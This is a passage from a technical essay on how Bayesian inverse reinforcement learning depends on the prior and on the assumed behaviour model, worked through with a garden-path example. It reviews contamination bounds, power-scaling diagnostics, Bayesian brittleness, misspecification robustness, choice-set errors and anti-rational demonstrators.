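| A | 1.464 | +0.750 | +0.036 | −0.678 |
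| B | 1.464 | −0.714 | +0.036 | +0.785 |
| C | 0.073 | −0.036 | −0.071 | −0.107 |

For ε = 0.1, the derivatives predict a range of 0.416 to 0.563 for the probability of A, while the exact range is 0.420 to 0.559. The predicted range is slightly too wide because, when Q fits the data better than P₀ does, w grows more slowly as ε increases.

The approximation is much worse when the prior conflicts with the data. For the analyst who began with 90 per cent on C, the derivative for "prefers path to grass" in the direction of A is 2.14. At ε = 0.1 the approximation gives a probability of 0.904, but the exact figure is 0.825. At ε = 0.2 it gives 1.118, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

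The ratio m_Q/m₀ is largest when Q puts all its weight on the hypothesis that fits the data best. Al-Labadi and Evans calculate this maximum for 20 observations from a normal distribution with variance 1, when the prior on its mean is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 1. The maximum is 4.7 when the observations average 0.26 and 2,097 when they average 4.09. In the second case, even an ordinary-looking Q, normal with mean 3 and variance 1, gives a ratio of 261.

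### Changing the prior's own parameters

Analysts often want to know what would happen if they changed a setting of their prior, such as its mean or variance. Call this setting λ and write the prior as P(R | λ). The posterior expectation of f is

E[f | D] = Σ f(R) P(D | R) P(R | λ) / Σ P(D | R) P(R | λ).

Differentiating P(R | λ) with respect to λ multiplies it by s(R), the derivative of log P(R | λ). The quotient rule then gives

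dE[f | D]/dλ = E[f s | D] − E[f | D] E[s | D],

which is the posterior covariance of f and s. Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, note that statisticians have published versions of this result many times, beginning with Diaconis and Freedman.

Suppose the reward for each surface in the garden has an independent Gaussian prior with mean μ and variance σ². For one surface's prior mean, s is (R − μ)/σ², so the sensitivity of its posterior mean is its posterior variance divided by its prior variance. If demonstrations have reduced the variance to a quarter of its prior value, raising the prior mean by 0.1 raises the posterior mean by 0.025. The choices between path and grass don't change the variance for gravel, so the ratio is 1 and gravel's posterior mean moves by the same amount as its prior mean.

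The samples that PolicyWalk and similar algorithms already produce are enough to estimate these derivatives:

1. For each sampled reward function, compute f and s.
2. Average the products of f and s.
3. Subtract the average of f times the average of s.

The calculation requires no new planning if f is a reward or the return of a fixed policy. It also works for mixing in another prior Q, with s(R) = Q(R)/P₀(R), and avoids computing m₀. But Q must be spread over the region that the samples cover, so the method can't handle a Q that puts all its weight on one reward function in a continuous problem. Samples from a random walk are correlated, so the analyst needs more of them than if they were independent.

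Some faster methods fit an approximate posterior instead of sampling. One common method, mean-field variational Bayes, treats groups of parameters as independent and typically underestimates their variances. A covariance calculated from this approximation can therefore make a result look less sensitive to the prior than it is. Giordano and colleagues instead differentiate the fitted approximation. In their experiments, the results closely matched those from sampling and took less than a tenth of the time. They tested general statistical models, not inverse reinforcement learning.

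### Raising the prior to a power

A prior over many rewards can have many parameters, and the analyst may not know which to check. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, offer a single automatic check. They raise the whole prior to a power α and renormalise it. Values of α above 1 strengthen the prior and values below 1 weaken it. They also raise the likelihood to a power, which is like changing the number of demonstrations.

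The sensitivity of the posterior expectation of f to each doubling of α is the covariance of f with log P(R), multiplied by log 2. Kallioinen and colleagues also measure how far the whole distribution of a parameter moves, on a scale from 0 to 1. They treat a movement of 0.05 or more per doubling as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal posterior, a movement of 0.05 corresponds to shifting the mean by about 0.3 standard deviations.

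If only the likelihood matters, the data dominate the posterior, and if both matter, the prior and the data may conflict. If the prior matters and the likelihood hardly does, the data contain little information about that parameter. In one test, Kallioinen and colleagues predicted body fat from thirteen measurements and gave all the coefficients the same prior. The check found a conflict for wrist circumference, which varies much less than the other measurements and so needs a larger coefficient. Scaling the prior to the data moved the coefficient from −1.45 to −1.86. Giving every weight the same prior is also an easy mistake to make in inverse reinforcement learning when the reward is a weighted sum of features in different units.

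However, the check fails for uniform priors, which are common in inverse reinforcement learning, because a uniform prior raised to any power is still uniform. In the garden, each hypothesis has a prior probability of one third before and after scaling. The check therefore gives A a prior sensitivity of zero, even though the prior alone determines the odds between A and B. A's sensitivity to the likelihood is only 0.025 per doubling, and it approaches zero as more choices are made in the same proportion.

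Kallioinen and colleagues acknowledge that power-scaling does not affect flat priors. They don't address parameters that are insensitive to both prior and likelihood, because they expect problems in fitting the model to reveal them. In the garden example there is nothing to fit, so no such warning appears. For the analyst who started with odds of nine to one for A over B, once C is negligible, doubling the power changes the odds to 81 to one and raises the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.988. The check detects this analyst's dependence on the prior but misses the first analyst's, although the choices support neither analyst's split between A and B.

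The result can also depend on how the analyst writes the prior. A uniform prior on the probability of choosing the path doesn't change under power-scaling. The same prior expressed in log-odds peaks in the middle, and squaring it makes the peak sharper. After the five choices, this reduces the probability that the person prefers the path from 0.891 to 0.855. Power-scaling a Gaussian prior changes its width but not its centre, so it can't show what would happen if the prior mean for gravel were higher.

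Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting a prior repeatedly until the diagnostic warnings disappear. In inverse reinforcement learning, switching to a uniform prior would always remove the warnings about the prior, but it would not resolve any question about A and B.

The covariance formula can fill this gap if the analyst chooses a change that affects the unidentified part of the reward. In the garden, the analyst can multiply the prior weight of A by exp(λ) and renormalise. The sensitivity of A's posterior probability to λ is 0.488 × 0.512, or 0.250. Raising the prior odds of A by 10 per cent increases its posterior probability from 0.488 to 0.512.

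*Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (Plummer, 2025) describes related diagnostics that analysts can also calculate from posterior samples. They include a measure of prior-data conflict and a way to identify outliers. Identifying outliers might help an analyst find demonstrations that the behaviour model explains badly.

### A derivative that grows with the data

For a continuous parameter, the worst-case derivative of the posterior as a whole with respect to the prior can grow as demonstrations accumulate. Suppose the base prior on the probability of choosing the path is uniform, and the person takes the path 80 per cent of the time. The largest possible value of m_Q/m₀ is 2.5 after five choices, 4.6 after 20 and 22.3 after 500. The ratio grows because Q can put all its weight on exactly 80 per cent, while the base prior is spread over the whole interval and a shrinking part of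 that interval fits the data.

Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local sensitivity diagnostics for Bayesian inference*, show that several measures of worst-case sensitivity grow in proportion to n^(k/2) for n observations and k parameters. With ten parameters, doubling the data multiplies these measures by 32. In the three-hypothesis version of the garden, the ratio can't exceed 1.5, because two thirds of the prior weight is always on the hypotheses that fit best.

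Some conclusions remain stable despite this growth. After 500 choices, the probability that the person prefers the path is so close to 1 that none of these contaminations changes it noticeably. A large derivative also gives a good approximation only when ε is very small. At ε = 0.1, extrapolating from the derivative gives Q 223 per cent of the posterior weight, but its exact share is 71 per cent.

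Restricting Q can prevent the growth. If Q's density is never more than twice the base density, m_Q/m₀ cannot exceed 2, whatever the data. Gustafson, in *Local sensitivity of posterior expectations*, finds that the class of allowed changes must shrink as the number of parameters increases, and that the results depend heavily on how one measures the size of a change. He also shows that inferences are least sensitive to Jeffreys' prior, which is unusable here because part of the reward is unidentified.

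### When the best policy jumps

A posterior mean usually responds smoothly to the prior, but the policy based on it can change abruptly. In the earlier garden case with the path closed, the detour is the best choice under the original prior because gravel's mean reward exceeds that of grass by 0.464, which is more than the detour cost of 0.3. Moving 0.01 of prior weight from B to A reduces this difference by 0.015, but the best choice switches from gravel to grass only when B's prior probability falls below 0.222.

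At the switching point, the two choices have the same expected return under the posterior, so the expected return doesn't jump. But the return the person actually gets does change. Taking the detour loses 0.3 if A is true, and crossing the grass loses 0.7 if B is true.

The analyst should therefore compare the derivative with the margin between the best policy and the next best. The margin here is 0.164, and contamination by A reduces it at a rate of 0.678, so by linear approximation the recommendation changes at an ε of about 0.24. The exact value is 0.27. This comparison is consistent with Watson and Holmes's view that analysts should judge model errors by their effect on decisions.

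In larger problems, many policies may be close to optimal, and one derivative won't show where the recommendation changes. In *A Bayesian computer model analysis of Robust Bayesian analyses*, Vernon and Gosling (2017) consider local methods inadequate when results depend on the prior in a strongly nonlinear way. They instead run the full analysis for a selection of priors and behaviour models, then fit a statistical model that predicts the results for other priors and models and estimates the error in its predictions.

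### Stability and brittleness

Derivatives describe very small changes. Sprungk proves a bound that also covers larger ones. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Rescale the likelihood so that its highest value is 1, and let Z be its average over the base prior. Then, for any other prior,

distance between posteriors ≤ (2/Z) × distance between priors.

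In the garden, Z is 0.683 and 2/Z is 2.93. Moving 0.01 of prior weight from B to A can therefore change the probability of any hypothesis by at most 0.029. The actual change is 0.015.

For a continuous parameter, this guarantee weakens as data accumulate. With the uniform prior on the probability of choosing the path, 2/Z is about 5 after five choices and 45 after 500. Suppose a second analyst uses the same prior but excludes probabilities between 0.79 and 0.81, so that the two priors are 0.02 apart. If the person keeps taking the path 80 per cent of the time, the first analyst's posterior concentrates at 0.80 and the second's at 0.79. The distance between the posteriors approaches 1, its maximum, but the analysts' estimates differ by only 0.01.

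Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, prove a seemingly opposite result. Two analysts with arbitrarily similar models can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, however much there is. In one example, an analyst estimates the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 from a single precise measurement of 0.5. The first model has a parameter θ, and values of θ near 1 make most measurements fall near 1. The second model is the same except that, when θ is below 0.999, measurements in a narrow interval around 0.5 are a billion times less likely. Because the interval is narrow, the two models give nearly the same distribution of measurements for every θ. But under the second model, a measurement of 0.5 is strong evidence that θ is at least 0.999, so the posterior estimate of the average is close to 1, compared with 0.5 under the first model.

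The same thing can happen in the garden. Suppose the person makes 50 choices and takes the path 40 times. Under A or B, the exact sequence has a probability of about seven in a trillion. Suppose a second behaviour model matches the Boltzmann model except that this sequence never occurs under A or B. For every hypothesis, the two models' predictions differ by at most seven in a trillion. But if the analyst observes the sequence, the posterior probability of C is 1 under the second model and less than one in a trillion under the Boltzmann model.

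Both theorems can be true because they define closeness differently. Owhadi and colleagues compare two models' predictions across all possible data. Sprungk's bound keeps the likelihood fixed and changes only the prior. He proves a similar bound for changes to the likelihood, but measures those changes at the observed data. In the garden, lowering the probability of the observed sequence from seven in a trillion to zero barely changes the predictions across all possible data, but it completely changes the likelihood at the observed data.

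Owhadi and colleagues also prove brittleness for classes of priors that fix only finitely many features, such as a few averages. This doesn't contradict Sprungk's bound either, because two priors can share those features and still be far apart in total variation. The moment class from the garden example is a simple case, with the probability of A ranging from 0 to 1 across its priors.

One objection to these results is that an analyst could construct such a model only after seeing the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst prior in any robust Bayesian analysis depends on the data. This is also true of the ε-contamination bounds. They also argue that learning and robustness conflict. In one of their examples, the upper bound on a probability is 0.5 before the data are observed. If every candidate model gives the observed data the same probability, the bound stays at 0.5 and the analyst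 learns nothing. If those probabilities can differ from a reference value by up to a factor of 2 in either direction, the bound rises to 0.8, and with a factor of 10 it rises to 0.99.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that choices are independent given the reward function and follow a fixed policy. This excludes the most contrived of these models, because a change to the behaviour model then can't single out one sequence of 50 choices. If the probability of choosing the path under each hypothesis could be wrong by up to 0.01, the probability that the person prefers path to grass, after the original five choices, would still be between 0.972 and 0.979. Owhadi and colleagues likewise find that Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes. Precise recordings of continuous actions, such as a driver's steering, are closer to the cases where they find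 it brittle. Even with a few discrete actions, a policy close to the Boltzmann policy can imply a very different reward function.

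## Sensitivity to the assumed model of behaviour

A wrong behaviour model can distort the inferred reward more than a wrong prior can, because the prior enters Bayes' theorem once, while the behaviour model adds a factor for every recorded action. More data can therefore increase this distortion.

### Changing β in the garden example

The rationality parameter β determines how much each choice counts as evidence. Each choice of the path multiplies the odds of A against C by e^β, and each choice of the grass divides them by e^β. Four choices of the path and one of the grass therefore multiply the odds by e^(3β).

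| β | Prefers path to grass (A or B) | Values the path itself (A) | Mean reward of gravel minus grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.450 | 0.349 |
| 1 | 0.976 | 0.488 | 0.464 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.499 | 0.498 |

Halving and doubling β gives a probability of 0.900 to 0.999 for "prefers path to grass", a wider range than the 0.953 to 0.988 over the density-ratio class with k = 2. The probability of A changes less. A and B predict the same behaviour at every β, so A's probability changes only because C's weight does. With the path closed, the detour to the gravel, which has a penalty of 0.3, remains the better choice at any β above 0.39.

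If the person keeps choosing in the same proportions, analysts using any of these three values of β end up nearly certain that the person prefers the path. A wrong β changes how fast the evidence accumulates but not which option it favours. Errors in other parts of the behaviour model can make the evidence favour the other option.

### Which errors a behaviour model tolerates

Skalse and Abate treat a behaviour model as a function that turns a reward function into a policy. Let f be the model that the analyst assumes and g the one that the demonstrator actually follows. If the true reward function is R*, the demonstrator's policy is g(R*). With enough data, the analyst learns this policy and infers some reward function R for which f(R) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

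1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
3. Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too.
4. f and g are different.

The first condition limits the error in the inferred reward. The second requires the method to work when f is correct, and the third rules out observed policies that are impossible under the analyst's model. Most results use the STARC distance, where a distance of 1 means that two reward functions rank policies in opposite order.

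For the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, Skalse and Abate find exactly which errors satisfy this definition. The model f is ε-robust to g if and only if g(R) = f(t(R)), where t is a transformation that never moves a reward function by more than ε. This means the demonstrator must behave exactly as the assumed model predicts for someone with slightly different values. Suppose path, grass and gravel are all available, and a person with the rewards in hypothesis A sometimes steps on the grass through inattention. If they do so exactly as often as a Boltzmann demonstrator who valued grass at 0.1, the analyst will infer 0.1 for grass, and the distance from the truth will be 0.045.

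Assuming the wrong β is especially harmless. Skalse and Abate (2023) had already found this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a cruder framework that only classes two reward functions as equivalent or not. A demonstrator with rewards R and β = 2 has the same policy as one with rewards 2R and β = 1. An analyst who wrongly assumes β = 1 therefore infers 2R, which ranks all policies in the same order as R. The distance between the inferred and true rewards is 0 for any positive β the analyst assumes. The same is true for the weight on entropy in the maximum-entropy model.

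This is compatible with the table above because the theorem assumes that the analyst knows the policy exactly and that 2R is one of the candidates. The garden example has only five choices, and none of its three hypotheses is a scaled copy of another.

More choices would fix the first problem, but if the hypotheses don't include a scaled copy of the person's true rewards, the inference can stay wrong however many choices are observed. Suppose the analyst adds a hypothesis D, under which path is worth 2, grass 0 and gravel 3. The person has the rewards in A and β = 2, so they take the path 88.1 per cent of the time. If the analyst assumes β = 1, A predicts 73.1 per cent and D predicts 88.1 per cent. As choices accumulate, the posterior concentrates on D, and the assistant sends the person onto the gravel even though they prefer the path.

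The scale also matters when an analyst compares inferred rewards with a penalty measured some other way. If path is worth 0.2 more than grass to someone with β = 2, an analyst who assumes β = 1 infers a difference of 0.4. The analyst would then recommend accepting a known penalty of 0.3 to avoid the grass, even though avoiding it is worth only 0.2.

### Small errors in the discount factor or the dynamics

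The results for the other parameters are much less reassuring. Skalse and Abate prove that when actions affect the next state, the standard behaviour models are not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5 if the analyst's discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's. A and B are also 0.5 apart when gravel is an option.

Their three-state example shows why. Suppose a person on the lawn can go straight indoors, for a reward of 0, or stop at a bench on the way. Walking to the bench has a reward of a, and walking from the bench to the house has a reward of b. With a discount factor of 0.9, stopping at the bench is worth a + 0.9b = 1. With β = 1, the person stops there 73.1 per cent of the time.

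An analyst who knows β but assumes a discount factor of 0.95 concludes that a + 0.95b = 1. Two solutions are a = 1, b = 0 and a = −37, b = 40. At the person's real discount factor of 0.9, the second solution makes the stop worth −37 + 36 = −1, so it ranks going straight indoors first, and its distance from the truth is 1. The inferred value of the stop at the real discount factor is 1 − 0.05b, so the ranking reverses when b exceeds 20. If the analyst had assumed 0.901, b would have to exceed 1,000. As with the slippery steps to the terrace, the theorem doesn't limit the size of the rewards.

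Skalse and Abate prove the same result for errors in the environment dynamics. In their example, an agent that tries to move right on a slippery grid is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right and −1 for any move to the left. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery grid, trying to move right has an expected reward of 1 under both functions, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Without slipping, the reward is 1 under the first and −1 under the second. An error this large in the dynamics can therefore reverse the ranking without any extreme rewards.

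In both cases, the wrong parameter turns ambiguity that already existed in the feasible set into errors about which policy is better.

### Small errors in the policy

Skalse and Abate prove that a behaviour model that always predicts nearly the right policy is guaranteed to give a nearly right inferred reward only if reward functions more than ε apart always lead to policies more than some δ apart under that model. No continuous behaviour model has this property for any ε below 1 and any positive δ, provided that the candidates include every reward function of some fixed length. The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models are both continuous, meaning that a small change in the rewards causes a small change in the policy.

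Two people who are nearly indifferent but lean opposite ways behave almost identically, even though the STARC distance between their reward functions is 1. With β = 1, someone who values the path 0.01 more than the grass takes it 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference takes it 49.75 per cent of the time. Telling them apart reliably would take roughly 100,000 choices, and a tiny flaw in the behaviour model would be enough to mistake one for the other.

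Excluding small rewards doesn't help, because adding 1,000 to the rewards of both surfaces makes them large without changing any choice, but excluding weak preferences does. In the garden example, the rewards of path and grass differ by exactly 1 under every hypothesis, so the predicted probability of taking the path is either 0.731 or 0.269, and a small error in the model can't make one look like the other.

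STARC also gives the largest possible error when a very weak preference is reversed, although this person would lose only 0.01 in reward by choosing the wrong surface. But someone with a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.01 would also take the path 50.25 per cent of the time, and they would lose 1 by choosing the wrong surface. So β affects how much reward is lost through a mistaken ranking, even though it doesn't affect the ranking that the analyst infers from an exact policy.

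### How far a prior on rewards helps

Because a single pair of implausible reward functions is enough to violate ε-robustness, Skalse and Abate also suggest a probabilistic version. The analyst chooses a set of likely reward functions that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, and uses an algorithm that returns a member of the set whenever one fits the observed behaviour. If the behaviour model is ε-robust within that set, the error in the inferred reward function is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

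The bench example shows how much this can help. Suppose the analyst gives a and b independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and learns the person's policy exactly. If the analyst still assumes a discount factor of 0.95, their posterior for b has mean 0.50 and standard deviation 0.725σ. The ranking is wrong if b is above 20.

| Prior standard deviation of each reward | Posterior probability of the wrong ranking |
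|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 |
| 10 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.39 |

All three analysts make the same error about the discount factor and see the same behaviour. With σ = 1, the inferred value of the stop at the correct discount factor is about 0.975, close to the true value of 1. This prior limits the effect of the error, but the analyst can't use the choices on the lawn to justify the prior, because they give no information about where on the line a + 0.95b = 1 the person's rewards lie. The justification has to come from elsewhere.

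Restricting the set of possible rewards does not prevent large errors. In the earlier example of the garden with a terrace, the climb has a known reward of −4 and each moment on the terrace is worth 1. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.5, so that climbing is worth −3 to them. An analyst who observes only the person's choices on the lawn will infer that a moment on the terrace is worth 0.96 if the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.51, but 0.11 if the analyst assumes 0.9. An analyst who assumes 0.9 mistakes impatience for a lack of interest in the terrace, and more observations on the lawn will not correct this.

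However, restricting the rewards makes such an error easier to detect. With β = 1, the second analyst expects a person who is already on the terrace to stay there 75 per cent of the time, but the person stays 88 per cent of the time. With unrestricted rewards, the analyst could explain both sets of choices and would not notice the error. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the maximum-entropy model can explain any policy that gives every action a positive probability. Therefore, a perfect fit with unrestricted rewards is no evidence for the behaviour model. If the person doesn't follow the model, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the person's own.

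### A more optimistic result and its conditions

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure errors differently and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They estimate the reward function's parameters θ by maximum likelihood, and measure the error in the inferred reward as the squared distance between the true and estimated parameters. They measure the error in the behaviour model as the relative entropy between the demonstrator's real policy and the policy the model predicts.

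Hong and colleagues first prove that, when actions are continuous, a demonstrator's policy can be arbitrarily close to the assumed one in every state while the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The demonstrator they construct has an odd preference for exactly the recorded actions, much like the models in the work on Bayesian brittleness. They consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice.

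Their positive result requires the policy to be strongly log-concave, meaning that each action's log-probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some constant c. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the relative entropy, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits.

If the analyst knows the policy exactly, the estimated parameters fit the behaviour at least as well as the true ones do under the assumed model. The improvement in fit can't exceed the relative entropy, because no model predicts the behaviour better than the demonstrator's actual policy. Strong log-concavity means that parameters far from the best fit are much worse at fitting the behaviour, so the limit on the improvement also limits the distance between the estimated and true parameters.

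In the garden, suppose the only unknown is how much more the path is worth than the grass. The analyst restricts this difference to between −2 and 2 and assumes β = 1, which makes c 0.105. If the true difference is 1 and the person's β is really 1.2, the relative entropy is 0.0037 and the bound on the squared error is 0.070. The analyst infers a difference of 1.2, so the actual squared error is 0.04. Skalse and Abate would count this as no error, since the ranking is correct.

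The condition fails if the analyst instead treats the rewards of path and grass as two unknowns, because adding the same constant to both doesn't change the probabilities. Then c is zero and there is no bound. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits best, and treat identification as a separate question. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, that squared distance is a poor guide to how two reward functions rank policies, and that log-concavity is an "opaque" condition that Hong and colleagues hardly examine. Hong and colleagues do give a counterexample, a small grid where moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

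Hong and colleagues also bound the relative entropy that results from a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the dynamics. These bounds grow in proportion to the error but are very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, the bound is 40, whereas a model that assigns both actions equal probability in every state has a relative entropy of at most 0.69.

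### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested their result on three 8 × 4 grids, where an agent could stop at a nearby waypoint with a reward of 1 or take a more dangerous route to a goal. They inferred the reward for reaching the goal, whose true value was 3. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the 30 per cent chance of moving in an unintended direction, and others were too short-sighted. In both cases the error in the inferred reward rose with the relative entropy, but less than proportionally. They found similar results in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, where the unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position.

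They also collected Lunar Lander games from 10 people. The players tended to misjudge the effect of gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the combined recordings and used it as the demonstrator. They then moved the assumed model step by step from a nearly optimal player towards this policy. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved, and a small error in the model never produced a very large error in the reward.

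This is encouraging evidence about real human mistakes, but the test was favourable in two ways. Only one number was unknown, and its range was known, so the analyst couldn't explain a player's mistakes by adding large rewards that cancel out, as in the bench example. The assumed model also moved directly towards the correct one. A researcher who corrects one human bias but leaves another in place might not see such steady progress.

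In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared the harm done by biases with the harm done by ignoring them. They simulated several kinds of irrational demonstrator in random environments and in a driving task, then inferred rewards with either the correct model of the bias or a Boltzmann model with β = 10. Using the wrong model did far more harm than any differences between the biases. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a reward at the bottom of a grid because a larger one at the top is too far away for them to consider. An analyst who assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

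### Wrong assumptions about the available options

The denominator of the Boltzmann formula covers every action the person could have taken, so the analyst must also know what the options were. Suppose that sprinklers were watering the grass on the four occasions when the garden walker took the path, so the path was the only real option. Those four choices carry no information, and the single choice of grass gives C a posterior probability of 0.576. An analyst who doesn't know about the sprinklers still gives C only 0.024. If the pattern continues, the correct probability of C approaches 1, while the probability this analyst calculates approaches 0.

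Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied such errors on four 20 × 20 grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person chose the best route from one set of options, and a robot interpreted that choice as if it came from a different set. The robot began with a uniform prior over the weights for lava and time spent. Freedman and colleagues ran 24 random cases for each type of error and measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did than it would have with the correct set. Regret is negative when the error helped.

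| Could the person choose the best route? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.228 |
| No | Does both | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every type of error, so the robot often ended up with an equally good policy. The high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7. In such cases, the person picks the least bad of several poor routes, but the robot's set contains only better ones. The robot then infers that the person wanted the worst route available, which is the opposite of their real preferences. With a standard deviation of 6.4 over 24 cases, the mean of 2.059 has a standard error of about 1.3.

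The first two rows have equal and opposite regrets. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. Real errors are rarely so evenly balanced. On a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed they had also considered a route that avoided the lava. Wrongly including this one route led to a regret of 0.666.

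Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options when in doubt. Their results support this when the person could have chosen the best route. The advice is worse in the sprinkler case, where the analyst mistakenly includes an option that the person didn't have and may like best.

### Priors over what the demonstrator believes

Analysts can also infer the demonstrator's beliefs about the environment instead of assuming they are correct. But someone who keeps trying a difficult shortcut may value the destination highly or overestimate their chance of success. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses a prior to separate these explanations. The log-prior is λ times the log-probability of the recorded transitions under the demonstrator's beliefs. A large λ means the analyst is confident that the demonstrator understands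 the environment. Because this prior depends on the recorded transitions, it works more like an extra likelihood term whose weight the analyst chooses.

Wei and colleagues applied their method to 100 recorded trajectories of a demonstrator walking to a goal in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid. They tried three values of λ, which sets the prior on the demonstrator's beliefs. With λ = 0.001, the method gave high rewards to squares well away from the goal and inferred that the demonstrator believed it could move diagonally towards the goal, which was impossible. With λ = 0.5 or 10, it gave high rewards only to squares near the goal and inferred belief in fewer impossible moves. The inferred rewards therefore depended on the prior on beliefs, even though the demonstrations and the prior on rewards stayed the same.

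Wei and colleagues tested their two algorithms in nine simulated robot-control settings, with ten expert trajectories each, and one or the other did best in six. These tests measured how well the robots moved, and the expert demonstrators could be expected to understand the physics. A large λ would suit those experts but not the Lunar Lander players who misjudged gravity. Wei and colleagues leave choosing suitable priors for biased people to future work.

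A method that treats all errors as random noise can also fail when demonstrators have mistaken beliefs. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) simulated a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible return under the inferred reward. For a maximum-entropy method with a fixed β, this shortfall fell only from 0.564 with one demonstrator to 0.550 with 20. The method had learned to reward the long walks that most demonstrators took because they didn't know about the portals.

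Kim and colleagues' own method replaces the behaviour model with a weaker assumption, that each demonstrator's policy achieves a return within a set limit of the best possible. It keeps every reward function that meets this condition for all the demonstrators, then picks the one that best separates them from a deliberately poor policy. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. The analyst still has to choose the limit, which was 0.1 in these tests. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward function, and one that is too high leaves more reward functions for the final rule to choose between.

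## Inferring the reward and the demonstrator's rationality together

A wrong behaviour model can distort the inferred reward, so an analyst might put a prior on the model as well and infer both from the same demonstrations. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis did this for the rationality parameter β. They gave it a gamma prior, which covers all the positive numbers, and their sampler draws a reward function and a value of β together.

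In the garden example, suppose β is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2. After the five choices, the probability that the person prefers path to grass is 0.961, compared with 0.976 when β is fixed at 1. More choices would also narrow down β, but only because every hypothesis fixes the difference between path and grass at 1. If the size of the rewards is not fixed, doubling them has the same effect as doubling β. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) avoids this by using a Dirichlet prior, under which the rewards of all states are non-negative and add up to one. The model then treats stronger preferences as more reliable choices.

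Most current Bayesian methods still require the designer to choose β. Bajgar and colleagues leave learning it to future work, but found in grid tests that setting it slightly too low seemed to do less harm than setting it slightly too high. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a separate rationality value for each feature of the task. Demonstrators give extra demonstrations while attending to features that their earlier ones left unclear. For the new demonstrations, the method assigns those features a high rationality value and the others a low one, and assumes that the reward function has stayed the same. It bases these values on the instructions to the demonstrator rather than inferring them from the demonstrations.

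### A person who prefers worse options

A gamma prior gives no weight to negative values of β. A demonstrator with β = −1 is anti-rational, choosing worse options as reliably as someone with β = 1 chooses better ones. We would rarely suspect anyone of this, but five choices in a garden can't rule it out, because an anti-rational person who prefers the grass takes the path 73.1 per cent of the time, as does someone with β = 1 who prefers the path by the same amount.

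The table shows the probability of "prefers path to grass" (A or B) for different prior weights on the anti-rational kind. The last column applies if the person keeps favouring the path.

| Prior weight on anti-rational | After five choices | After very many choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.976 | approaches 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.971 | approaches 0.995 |
| 0.1 | 0.926 | approaches 0.947 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

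To see where these figures come from, write w for the weight on the anti-rational kind, and L(A) and L(C) for the likelihoods under the ordinary Boltzmann model. An anti-rational person with the rewards in A behaves like an ordinary person with the rewards in C, and the reverse is also true. The likelihood ratio of A to C is therefore

[(1 − w) L(A) + w L(C)] / [(1 − w) L(C) + w L(A)].

With w = 0.5, the ratio is 1 for every possible record, so the probability of "A or B" stays at its prior value of two thirds. With w = 0.1, the ratio can't exceed 9, so the probability can't exceed 18/19, or about 0.947.

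What the analyst infers about rationality depends on which hypotheses they include. With w = 0.1, the probability that the person is anti-rational falls from 0.1 to 0.056 after the five choices, but only because two of the three hypotheses favour the path. If the person had taken the grass four times and the path once, the same analyst would have raised the probability to 0.172.

An analyst can also vary only the part of the prior that data can't revise and compute the resulting range of probabilities. When the analyst assumed the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the range for "prefers path to grass" was a single number, 0.976. If the analyst also allows for anti-rational people, both policies are compatible with either preference, and the range is 0 to 1.

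### Every reward function fits every policy

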